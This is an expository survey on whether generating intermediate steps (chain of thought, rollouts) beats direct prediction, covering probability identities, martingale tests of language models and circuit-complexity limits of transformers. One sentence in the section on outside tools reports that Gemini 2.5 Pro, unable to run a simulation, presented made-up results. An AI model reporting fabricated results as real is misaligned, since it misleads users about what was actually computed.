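# Whether Generating Intermediate Steps Improves on Direct Prediction in Language Models and Sequence Predictors

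## What is being compared when a model writes out steps instead of answering at once?

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce text, the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the input and runs again on the longer input. A forecasting model can work the same way. For example, it can predict tomorrow's temperature, then treat that prediction as a measurement and predict the next day's temperature. Both kinds of model can also predict the wanted answer directly from the input, without the intermediate steps. Theorists have studied when generating these steps gives better answers, and their results look contradictory because they compare different things.

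For language models, the practice goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They began the prompt (the text a user gives the model) with a few worked examples, each with an input, a chain of thought and an output, whereas the examples in earlier prompts had only an input and an output. The model then wrote its own steps before answering.

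### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose it picks "all". On the longer input it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For an input x and a continuation of three tokens the general rule reads

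p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂),

and longer continuations add more factors of the same form. This factorisation is the chain rule of probability. It assumes nothing about language and holds for every distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, draw the consequence that a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any such distribution. Going token by token therefore rules nothing out in principle, though what a network of fixed size can work out in a single pass is a separate matter with its own theorems.

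A decoding method then chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "all" with probability 0.44. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling more like greedy decoding. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

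Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that sampling token by token is equivalent to drawing a whole sequence from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding, however, is not guaranteed to find the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuations have probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, missing one of probability 0.36. The most probable sequence is also not always a sensible target. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it is extremely unlikely to occur.

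During training, a model predicts each token of a real text from the true tokens before it, even where it would have generated different ones. This is called teacher forcing. During generation, it predicts from its own earlier outputs instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that people often confuse the two, which hides the cause of failures. A model may predict well from true text but go wrong once its input includes its own mistakes, and much of the theory concerns whether such mistakes grow or shrink. Or it may never have learned to predict well from true text, in which case checking during generation won't fix the problem.

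### Seven times twenty-six

Write x for the input, z for the generated steps and y for the answer. Direct prediction goes from x to y in one pass, with no generated output fed back. For numbers, this means regressing the target on the input. A rollout first generates z from x, then y from both:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

When z consists of tokens written before a final answer, the rollout is a chain of thought. The probability that a sampled rollout ends in the answer y is the sum of p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) over all possible z. If every factor were the exact probability, this sum would equal p(y | x), the direct prediction. But a trained network computes the direct prediction from the question alone and p(y | x, z) from the question plus the written steps, so the two distributions over answers can differ. Any change in accuracy from sampling steps comes from that difference.

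*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the product 7 × 26. Direct prediction is a single lookup, which succeeds only if the model has stored 182 as the answer to "7 × 26". The rollout goes through four small questions.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 × 14 | 140 |
| 3 | 7 × 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 140 + 42 | 182 |

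Here x is "7 × 26", y is the answer, 182, and z is everything in between. A lookup table for all products of a one-digit and a two-digit number has 900 entries. The rollout needs the 100 products of single digits, plus a way to multiply by ten and a way to add. For two three-digit numbers, the lookup table grows to 810,000 entries, while the rollout uses the same 100 products in more steps.

Zhang and colleagues care more about a second advantage, which is that steps turn an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. A model trained only on the elementary operations can still work out 4 × 23 through 8, 80, 12 and 92, even though it has never seen that question. But mistakes also carry through the steps. A model that answers 15 to the first question in the table arrives at 192, so an error of one becomes an error of ten.

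The example is simpler than a real language model. Zhang and colleagues take the sequence of questions as given (they call it a "chain rule", which is unrelated to the rule of probability above), and the learned model supplies only the answers. A real model must also come up with the questions, starting with "7 × 2". Zhang and colleagues also assume that the text so far determines each next token, which leaves out sampling. An answer such as 182 may itself take several tokens, in which case even a direct answer involves feeding some output back into the model. Zhang and colleagues still count it as direct because the prompt asks for no steps. The framework in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem by treating only the last generated token as the answer.

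### What counts as a better answer

We compare the two routes using a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For numerical targets, this is usually squared loss, (y − ŷ)², where y is the true value and ŷ is the prediction. For a model that outputs probabilities, it is usually log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the log loss of the model above is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Because a logarithm turns a product into a sum, adding up the log losses at every position gives the log loss of the whole sequence. Teacher forcing therefore trains the model to give entire texts high probability, even though it works one token at a time.

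The Bayes predictor has the lowest possible expected loss given the input, so it depends on which loss is used. Suppose that for some input x the target is 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3.

- Under squared loss the Bayes predictor is the conditional mean, 7, with an expected loss of 21. No prediction made from x alone does better.
- Under log loss it is the true distribution itself, 0.7 and 0.3, with an expected loss of about 0.61.
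- If only exact hits count, it is the most probable value, 10, which is wrong 30% of the time.

The remaining loss comes from the target's own randomness, so a better model cannot remove it. Sampling the output also adds loss. If a model predicts the distribution exactly but answers with a random draw from it, its expected squared loss is 42, twice that of answering 7. Sampling alone can therefore make a rollout do worse than direct regression, even when all its probabilities are correct.

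The Bayes predictor requires knowing the true distribution, but in practice people fit a class of models to data. The class is well specified if it contains the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. The results of several comparisons between rollouts and direct regression depend on whether the class is well specified.

### Three kinds of rollout

Researchers use "chain of thought" for procedures that have little in common beyond feeding outputs back.

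For language models, z is the written working that leads to the answer y. The loss is measured on y, and z can be anything that helps the model reach it. Many derivations lead to an answer such as 182, so there is often no single true z to compare against. Training on steps therefore requires someone to write some out.

In forecasting, the intermediate outputs are predictions of future measurements. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, study series in which each value is a weighted sum of the last few values plus random noise. Their model predicts the next value, adds it to the data as if it were an observation, moves the window along by one and predicts again. If the rule is "0.8 times the last value, plus noise" and the last observation is 10, the forecasts are 8, 6.4 and 5.12. Direct prediction would instead regress the value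 three steps ahead on the observed past. Zhou and colleagues call their procedure chain-of-thought inference, but the forecast 6.4 differs from a step of arithmetic such as "7 × 2 = 14" because it may be wrong even if the model is perfect, since the future noise is unpredictable.

Some studies test forecasters over 50 steps both by rollout and with teacher forcing. With teacher forcing, the model is given the true forty-ninth value, so its fiftieth prediction is only one step ahead. In a rollout, the model uses its own earlier predictions, so the fiftieth is 50 steps from the last real observation. A model that scores well with teacher forcing may still do poorly in a rollout.

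A rollout can also revise the same estimate repeatedly. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) give a model example inputs and outputs generated by hidden weights, and ask for the weights. The model is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models, and its behaviour can be calculated exactly. It starts from an estimate of zero, produces an improved one, appends that to the prompt, then processes all the examples again to improve it further. If there is one weight with a true value of 3, and each update halves the remaining error, the estimates are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each intermediate output is a complete attempt at the answer, so the process can stop after any update, and stopping after the first is direct prediction. The model is trained only on that first update, so the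 later steps rely on the update still working when it starts from an estimate other than zero.

Because of these differences, a result about one kind of intermediate step may not apply to another. A proof about the forecasting rollout relies on the fed-back values standing in for noisy future data, so it does not apply to a chain of thought, where the intermediate tokens need not predict anything in the world.

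### Better, with what held equal?

The claim that writing out steps works better than answering directly is incomplete unless it specifies what the model was given in each case. Multiplication shows how much this matters.

Writing out steps gives a model no information about the answer beyond what the input contains. The input "7 × 26" already determines the answer, so the best possible direct predictor, one that can be any function of the input, gets 182 every time, and steps cannot improve on that. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for forecasts under squared loss, no function of the observed past, including one that uses rollouts, has a lower expected error than the conditional mean given that past. These results concern the best possible direct predictor, and how close a regression fitted to a few hundred observations comes to it is a separate question.

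The comparison can instead hold the model's size equal by using the same network with and without steps. The network may have room for the 100 products of single digits but not for 900 longer products, or it may be unable to do the whole calculation in one pass. In either case, writing out steps can give better results than answering directly, even though the steps add no information. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) attributes the extra power to the additional computation steps and lasting record of intermediate results that generated tokens provide, and notes that the gain depends on the resources allowed.

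But models of equal size can use different amounts of computation per answer. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens runs the network about 1,000 times, in sequence, before the answer appears, while direct prediction runs it once. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes traces of thousands of tokens in modern reasoning models, often much longer than the answers they lead to. In Takanami and Pehlevan's model, too, computation grows in proportion to the number of refinements. A comparison at equal computation would give the direct predictor more to work with, such as a deeper network. Theorems that only add steps to a fixed network do not make that comparison.

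A comparison can also hold training data equal. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* compares end-to-end supervision, where each training example shows only the input and the final answer, with chain supervision, where it also shows the steps in between. It compares them by sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Counting examples favours chain supervision to some extent, because an example with steps contains more facts than one without. The table above contains four facts, for instance, while "7 × 26, 182" contains one. Both learners may generate steps when they answer, so a result about supervision does not by itself show whether generating steps is better than answering directly.

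Theorems that seem to contradict each other often differ only in what counts as a direct predictor. Zhou and colleagues prove that a rollout cannot beat the best direct forecast, and theorists of computation prove that the same transformer can solve more problems with intermediate tokens than without. Both are correct, because in the forecasting theorem the direct predictor can be any function, while in the computational ones it is limited to what one network can compute in one pass.

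## Can a model learn anything about the answer from text it generated itself?

As the 7 × 26 example illustrated, steps that a model writes from the input alone add no information about the answer. This is the most general argument against rollouts, because it holds for every model, task and loss, even when the input does not determine the answer.

### The data-processing argument

Suppose a model generates steps z using only the input x, its fixed weights and some random numbers. The random numbers have no connection with the true answer y. Once x is known, knowing z as well does not change the odds on y:

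P(y | x, z) = P(y | x).

In information theory, this means that y and z have zero mutual information given x, so once x is known, knowing either one does not reduce uncertainty about the other. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) states loosely as "post-processing cannot increase information".

It follows that steps cannot lower the Bayes risk, the expected loss of the Bayes predictor. Fix an input x and let L(a) be the expected loss from answering a. A predictor that also reads the steps z may give different answers for different z, but z is independent of y given x, so each answer a still has expected loss L(a). Averaging these losses over z cannot give a value below the minimum of L, and a direct predictor reaches that minimum by always giving the best single answer.

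A model can write down a fact from its training that is not in the question but may be relevant to the answer. The direct predictor has the same weights, however, so for a trained model the equation should condition on both x and the weights.

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) applies the argument to tutoring. A student works out (−2)² and writes −4. The student may have read the expression as −(2²), multiplied −2 by 2, or made a slip. Suppose a slip has probability 10% and the other two explanations 45% each. Any diagnosis from this one answer is then wrong at least 55% of the time, and Xu and Yu prove that a chain of thought generated from the problem and the student's answer cannot lower that minimum. A second question can lower it. On (−3)², misreading the expression gives −9 and multiplying by 2 gives −6, so a student who repeats the mistake reveals which one it was.

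### Averaging over rollouts returns the direct answer

A related result concerns the model's own probabilities, and it holds even if they are wrong. Suppose they all come from one joint distribution q(z, y | x). By the law of total probability, the average answer after steps, weighted by how often the model generates each set of steps, then equals the direct answer:

q(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) · q(y | x, z).

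Suppose a model directly gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. The average over all its rollouts must also be exactly 0.6, so if half of them raise the probability to 0.8, the other half must lower it to 0.4 on average. A vote over many sampled rollouts favours the same answer as the direct prediction.

A language model does not satisfy this identity automatically. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that any sequence of next-step predictions fixes exactly one joint distribution. But a direct answer and an answer after steps appear at different positions in the text, and the chain rule does not require "yes" to be as probable in first place as in hundredth place, averaged over the text in between. A model satisfies the identity only if it has learned to treat the answer as the same quantity in both places.

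Repeated observations allow a clean test of this. Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. After n observed tosses t₁, …, tₙ, the next toss and any later one must therefore have the same distribution:

q(tₙ₊₁ = heads | t₁, …, tₙ) = q(tₙ₊ₖ = heads | t₁, …, tₙ) for all n and k ≥ 1.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls this the martingale property. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value, and the successive forecasts here form one. The left side is direct prediction. To get the right side from a next-step model, one generates the k − 1 tosses in between, predicts from the longer sequence and averages over many rollouts.

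Every Bayesian predictor that treats the tosses as independent given the coin's bias has the property, so a model that lacks it is not such a predictor. A model that has the property may still not be exchangeable, because exchangeability also requires, for example, that forecasts not depend on the order of past tosses.

### Four real tosses and an imagined fifth

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and a predictor starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads in four tosses, this is 4/6, or 2/3. Now suppose the predictor samples a fifth toss from its own probabilities and treats the result as a real observation.

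| Imagined toss | Probability | New forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 4/7 |

The average of the new forecasts is 2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 14/21, which is 2/3 again. But any single rollout ends at 5/7 or 4/7, and this adds a variance of 2/3 · 1/3 · (1/7)², about 0.0045. The expected squared error in forecasting the next real toss rises from 0.2222 to 0.2268. (If the predictor only has to call heads or tails, the imagined toss does no harm, because both forecasts favour heads.)

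A real fifth toss would move the forecast to the same two values with the same probabilities as an imagined one, but it would lower the expected error to 0.2177 because it depends on the coin's bias. The imagined toss depends only on what the predictor already believed, so given the data, it is independent of the next real toss. Steps are useless here because of this independence. The martingale property alone would not make them useless, since forecasts that learn from real evidence have it too.

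*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) uses generated data to measure how uncertain a predictor already is. If the predictor keeps generating tosses, its forecast settles on some value, and across many rollouts these values follow the posterior distribution of the coin's bias. In one of the paper's examples, each rollout added 1,000 generated observations to ten real ones, and the spread of the final estimates of an unknown average closely matched the exact posterior. A single rollout gives a worse forecast than stopping early. For the coin, answering from one endless rollout raises the expected squared error to 0.254.

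### Do language models have the property?

Falck and colleagues worry about cases like a clinical trial in which a company, halfway through, asks a language model to generate data for the remaining patients before deciding whether to continue. If the generated data shifts the prediction on average, the model has in effect made up evidence.

In the simplest experiment, the prompt described independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias and listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. The true probability of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each model generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the observed data. Falck and colleagues compared the averages of each continuation's first and second halves and checked the correlations between nearby tosses. They used a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

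Most models stayed within that range over short continuations, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them fell outside it over longer ones. When Llama 2 and Mistral, two openly available models, continued 100 tosses for another 1,000, they drifted steadily towards the outcome coded as 1, although nothing in the observed tosses justified a trend.

Draws from a normal distribution gave clearer failures. With a true mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 broke the property within 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 did not break it in that setting, but its values had a variance of 0.71, which is too low because the prompt gave the variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that. The tasks are small and artificial and the models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems. They still show that training on next-token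 prediction does not guarantee the property.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, but not on better answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy was 50% with repeated answering and 78% with direct answering. Kim and colleagues then added to the prompt five answers that the model had given independently to the plain question. Accuracy returned to 78%, and on two other benchmarks it returned to within 0.2 points of the direct result. The text fed back to the model contained only answer letters, with no working. It either lowered accuracy or barely changed it, as one would expect of text that adds no information.

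Chains of thought are a harder case, because their steps are not repeated observations. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used the more general condition that a coherent reasoner's starting belief should not predict which way its belief will move. They had a second model identify the beliefs expressed in each chain, then regressed the change in belief on the starting belief. The slope should be zero, but with chain of thought it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

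The average slope of belief change against starting belief was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, the expected change in a single reasoning step is 0.05 higher when the starting belief is 0.8 than when it is 0.3. Independent errors in measuring the starting belief would push the slope below zero, so they don't explain the result. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero also had less accurate probabilities, which suggests the reasoning unduly reinforced the models' first guesses. He et al. did not find this link for decisions on academic papers, where the "correct" answer is noisy.

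### What the argument leaves open

The data-processing argument assumes a predictor that extracts all the information in its input. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show that real models can fall far short of this. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. In the prompt, they gave each model all the relevant probabilities and the results so far, and asked how likely each class was. The prompt therefore determined the correct answer, and no further text could add information. Without written reasoning, all five models they tested strayed far from the exact posterior after a few experiments. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and they came close to the exact posterior when using it.

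The steps supplied computation. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) derives a lower bound on a model's error that falls as the model's internal states gain information about the answer from step to step. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which only caps that information at what the input and weights already contain, so a network that cannot extract all of it in one pass has room to extract more in later steps.

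Such gains also require incoherence, because averaged rollouts can beat the direct answer to a question only if the two sides of the total-probability identity differ. Suppose a model gives each of 100 numbers a 0.5 probability of being prime, and half of them are. Working through the divisions moves each probability to 0 or 1, and the squared error falls from 0.25 to zero. For any one number, every rollout reaches the same result, so their average is 0 or 1 rather than the direct answer of 0.5. Across the 100 numbers the changes cancel out, so He and colleagues' condition still holds. A model can therefore break the identity on individual questions because it has done useful work, as with the primes, or because it has made an error, as with the coin tosses.

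The argument puts the same limit on how well both routes can do, but it also leaves open which route gets closer to that limit when a model is trained on limited data. With 7 × 26, for instance, a model may have good estimates for the steps and a poor one for the direct answer.

The steps may also draw on something outside the model. If a step brings in a search result, a measurement or a student's reply, z can depend on the true answer in ways that x does not reveal, and the Bayes risk can fall. A calculator adds computation but no information, because its output follows from what the model typed into it. Filbry and colleagues found that added computation helped in a harder version of the protein task, where the exact answer had no closed formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but, with no way to run one, reported made-up results. Once it could execute Python code,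 it ran a real simulation and matched the Bayesian predictor.

A checker can help even if it is unreliable. *Debate or Vote* (2025) studies debate between copies of a model. It represents each copy's belief by counts, much like the coin tosses, and adds the other copies' answers to those counts. It proves that a copy's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round if the others' average belief equals its own. For example, a copy with four counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 2/3 in the correct answer. Reading one more answer changes this to 5/7 or 4/7, but the expected belief is still 2/3. If a checker discards half of the wrong answers before the copy reads them, the expected belief rises to about 0.683.

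*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar upward drift by weighting answers by confidence, which works if confidence is correlated with being right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from each copy's private critique of the debate, if training has made the critiques favour the truth. Neither method needs outside information, because a model's confidence and critiques come from the same input and weights as its answers. They help because counting the answers alone leaves out part of what the model can work out.

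## What can a transformer compute with intermediate steps that it cannot compute in one pass?

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information to each position in the text from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes it. The fifth layer's computation at one position can use the fourth layer's results from other positions, but not their fifth-layer results. A network with 40 layers can therefore do a great deal of work in parallel, but only about 40 rounds in which each depends on the last in one pass, however long the input or hard the question.

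Generating a token gets around this limit. The token goes back into the network at the first layer, so the next pass starts from a result that took all 40 layers to compute. After 100 tokens, the model has done about 4,000 rounds of computation instead of 40. Theorists have worked out which problems need the extra rounds, mostly by comparing transformers with circuits, whose serial work is easy to measure.

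### One pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. If every gate computes its output as soon as its inputs arrive, depth measures how long the circuit takes.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, and all but NOT can read any number of bits. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count. Without majority gates, the class is called AC0. It is provably smaller because AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s).

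*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC0 problems in one pass. The usual method is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and stack these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth stays constant however long the input gets. The circuits need majority gates because attention can average over every position in the input.

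This bound assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, which is just enough to tell n positions apart (10 bits for 1,000 positions, 20 for a million). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the number of bits stays constant as inputs get longer, the network can solve only problems in the smaller class AC0. The network rounds after every addition, so adding 1 eventually stops changing the total, just as 1,000 + 1 is still 1,000 with three significant digits. Unlimited precision would make transformers much more powerful, but no real computer offers it.

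### Rearranging five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row and the input is a list of n instructions for rearranging them. The question is whether the row ends up in its original order.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Swap the first two | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| Move the first to the end | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| Swap the first and last | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| Move the last to the front | 1 2 3 4 5 |

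One example is tracking the order of five objects in a row as a list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction is a permutation of the five objects, and the order after k instructions is given by the product of the first k permutations. A transformer can solve the problem with a chain of thought by writing down the order after each instruction. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so each order can be a single token.

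*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how to build a transformer that does this. At step k, the transformer does three things.

1. It reads the current row from the token it has just generated.
2. It uses attention to fetch instruction k. To know what k is, it attends equally to a marker at the start of the text and to the tokens generated so far, with a value of 1 for the marker and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/k. Each instruction works out its own place in the list in the same way. A normalisation step then turns these fractions into vectors that match perfectly only when the two places are the same.
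3. Its feed-forward network looks up the new row from the current row and the instruction. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations, however long the list is.

After n steps, one more token gives the answer. The same construction works for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Such machines solve the problems called regular languages.

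Li and colleagues argue that a transformer probably cannot skip the written rows and answer in one pass. They use a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 about NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like log n. Barrington showed that a constant-depth circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a list of permutations of five objects. If TC0 circuits could solve the permutation problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

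Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but nobody had proved it as of August 2026. At that time, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question whether TC0 differs from P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have answered that question too, because P contains NC1.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not matter much for this problem at realistic lengths. A network can multiply the permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only about log₂ n rounds. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses such a tree to recognise any regular language without written steps, with a number of layers that grows like log n. If each level of the tree took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for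 about a million permutations. No such shortcut is known for some other problems, such as finding the output of an arbitrary circuit described in the input, where each gate may need the output of the one before it. A network of fixed depth should start to fail on these at much shorter input lengths.

### What a longer chain adds

Very short chains add little. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, before it answers. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. If the chain has about log n tokens for an input of length n, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of n. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that transformers with such chains can solve only problems in TC0, or in AC0 if precision is constant. Merrill and Sabharwal give a looser upper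 bound for their version of the model, but they know of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps helps.

Longer chains let a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each generated token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. No token contains the whole tape, so to determine what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position, then finds the latest token that wrote a symbol there. In this way, t tokens can simulate t steps.

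Li and colleagues instead have the transformer simulate a circuit, generating one token per gate. For the circuit "x₂ and not x₁", the first token is the value of "not x₁", and the second is the circuit's output, computed from that value and x₂. Each position's encoding stores which gate comes next and where its inputs are. A chain of T tokens can evaluate any circuit with T gates, however deep. Their proof allows a different transformer for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use one for all lengths.

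The table gives the results for inputs of length n, using numbers with about log n bits.

| Number of steps | Problems that become solvable | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (direct prediction) | TC0 |
| About log n | No known example | TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the permutation problem | About n² time, and memory proportional to n |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a path connects two points in a directed graph | About n⁴ time, and memory proportional to n² |
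| Any power of n | Everything in P | P |

The last row is exact, because transformers with polynomially many steps can solve all the problems in P and no others. Merrill and Sabharwal change the standard architecture in some ways for their constructions, such as normalising only part of a layer's input, and they point out that running a large model a polynomial number of times would often be impractical.

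### Why a slightly longer chain can do more

The table leaves open whether, say, n² steps can really solve more problems than n steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that they can. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with at most a constant times r(n) steps. Then for every ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)),

where the symbol ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. The function r(n) must be at least n, must never decrease and must meet some mild conditions on how smoothly it grows. With r(n) = n, for example, some problems are solvable in n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of n steps.

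The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, so the theorem carries over to transformers. But the simulations are inefficient, so this argument alone shows only that transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ steps than with n.

Le and colleagues narrow the gap with a method called padding. Suppose that n steps could solve everything that n² steps can, and take any problem that n³ steps can solve. Add about n^1.5 blank symbols to each input, so that an input of 100 tokens becomes one of 1,100. The problem can still be solved in n³ steps, and n³ is about the square of the new length. By assumption, some transformer can therefore solve the padded problem in a number of steps proportional to the new length, or about n^1.5. Another transformer can take the original input,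 write the blanks itself and then continue as the first one would. Writing the blanks and solving the padded problem take about n^1.5 steps each, and the total is less than n² for long inputs.

So if n² steps were no better than n steps, then n³ steps would be no better either. Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ and then n⁹, which contradicts the separation from the classical theorem. Padding does not work for chains shorter than the input, so it is not known whether the same hierarchy exists for them. Le and colleagues expect that it does.

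Their theorem does not rely on any unproved conjecture. Anything a transformer can do in one pass it can also do with n steps, so a single pass provably cannot solve some problems that n^1.01 steps can. But the proof does not give a natural example of such a problem. It also does not show whether a single pass can solve the permutation problem, because n steps are already enough to solve it.

### Specific problems that need depth or steps

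Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit for a specific task, again without relying on an unproven conjecture. The task is a series of L lookups in tables in the prompt, where each lookup needs the result of the one before. For example, the first lookup might give a person's employer, and the second the city where that employer was based in a given year.

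The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, with the question at the end. A position can attend only to earlier positions, so the computation at a table's positions cannot depend on which entry the question will need. Chen and colleagues prove that, with this ordering, a transformer with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of n, where width means the number of attention heads times their dimension times the bits of precision. A width that grows only as a power of log n is enough for a transformer with L + 1 layers, or for one with a single layer that writes L intermediate results.

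This shows that steps can replace layers, but the bound is much too weak to limit real models. It rules out L layers only when the width is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For a prompt of a million tokens, this limit is about 2.4 for one layer and 1.06 for two. By comparison, a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has a width of 65,536.

Researchers have also studied how short a chain can be. For parity, the obvious chain gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. For the input 1011, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no chain for parity can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes hard attention, in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score.

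A model doesn't necessarily need a step for every few bits when the answer depends on every bit, even though each hard-attention head reads only one position. For example, a single head can check in one pass whether all the bits are 1 by attending to a 0 if there is one. This works because the position the head attends to depends on the whole input.

The proof by Amiri and colleagues fixes a fraction of the input bits in advance, chosen to draw the heads' attention to them. Each value the network computes then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so each token in the chain can be fixed by fixing a bounded number of further bits. If that number is 50 and the chain has n/1,000 tokens, this fixes n/20 more bits. The answer is now fixed while most of the input is still free to change. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

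The same method divides regular languages into two groups. A hard-attention transformer can recognise any regular language in AC0 with no intermediate steps, but for any other regular language it needs a number of steps proportional to the input length. Amiri and colleagues also prove that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path exists in a graph.

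These bounds do not carry over directly to real transformers, whose attention can average over many positions. Still, Amiri and colleagues could shorten the chain only a little when they trained ordinary transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the chain recorded at least about every third parity and failed when it skipped more.

### A single neuron is enough

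*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that the power of long chains does not depend on attention. Its model is a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron cannot compute even the parity of two bits in one pass, but when it runs repeatedly on its own outputs, it can simulate any circuit of s such neurons in about s² steps.

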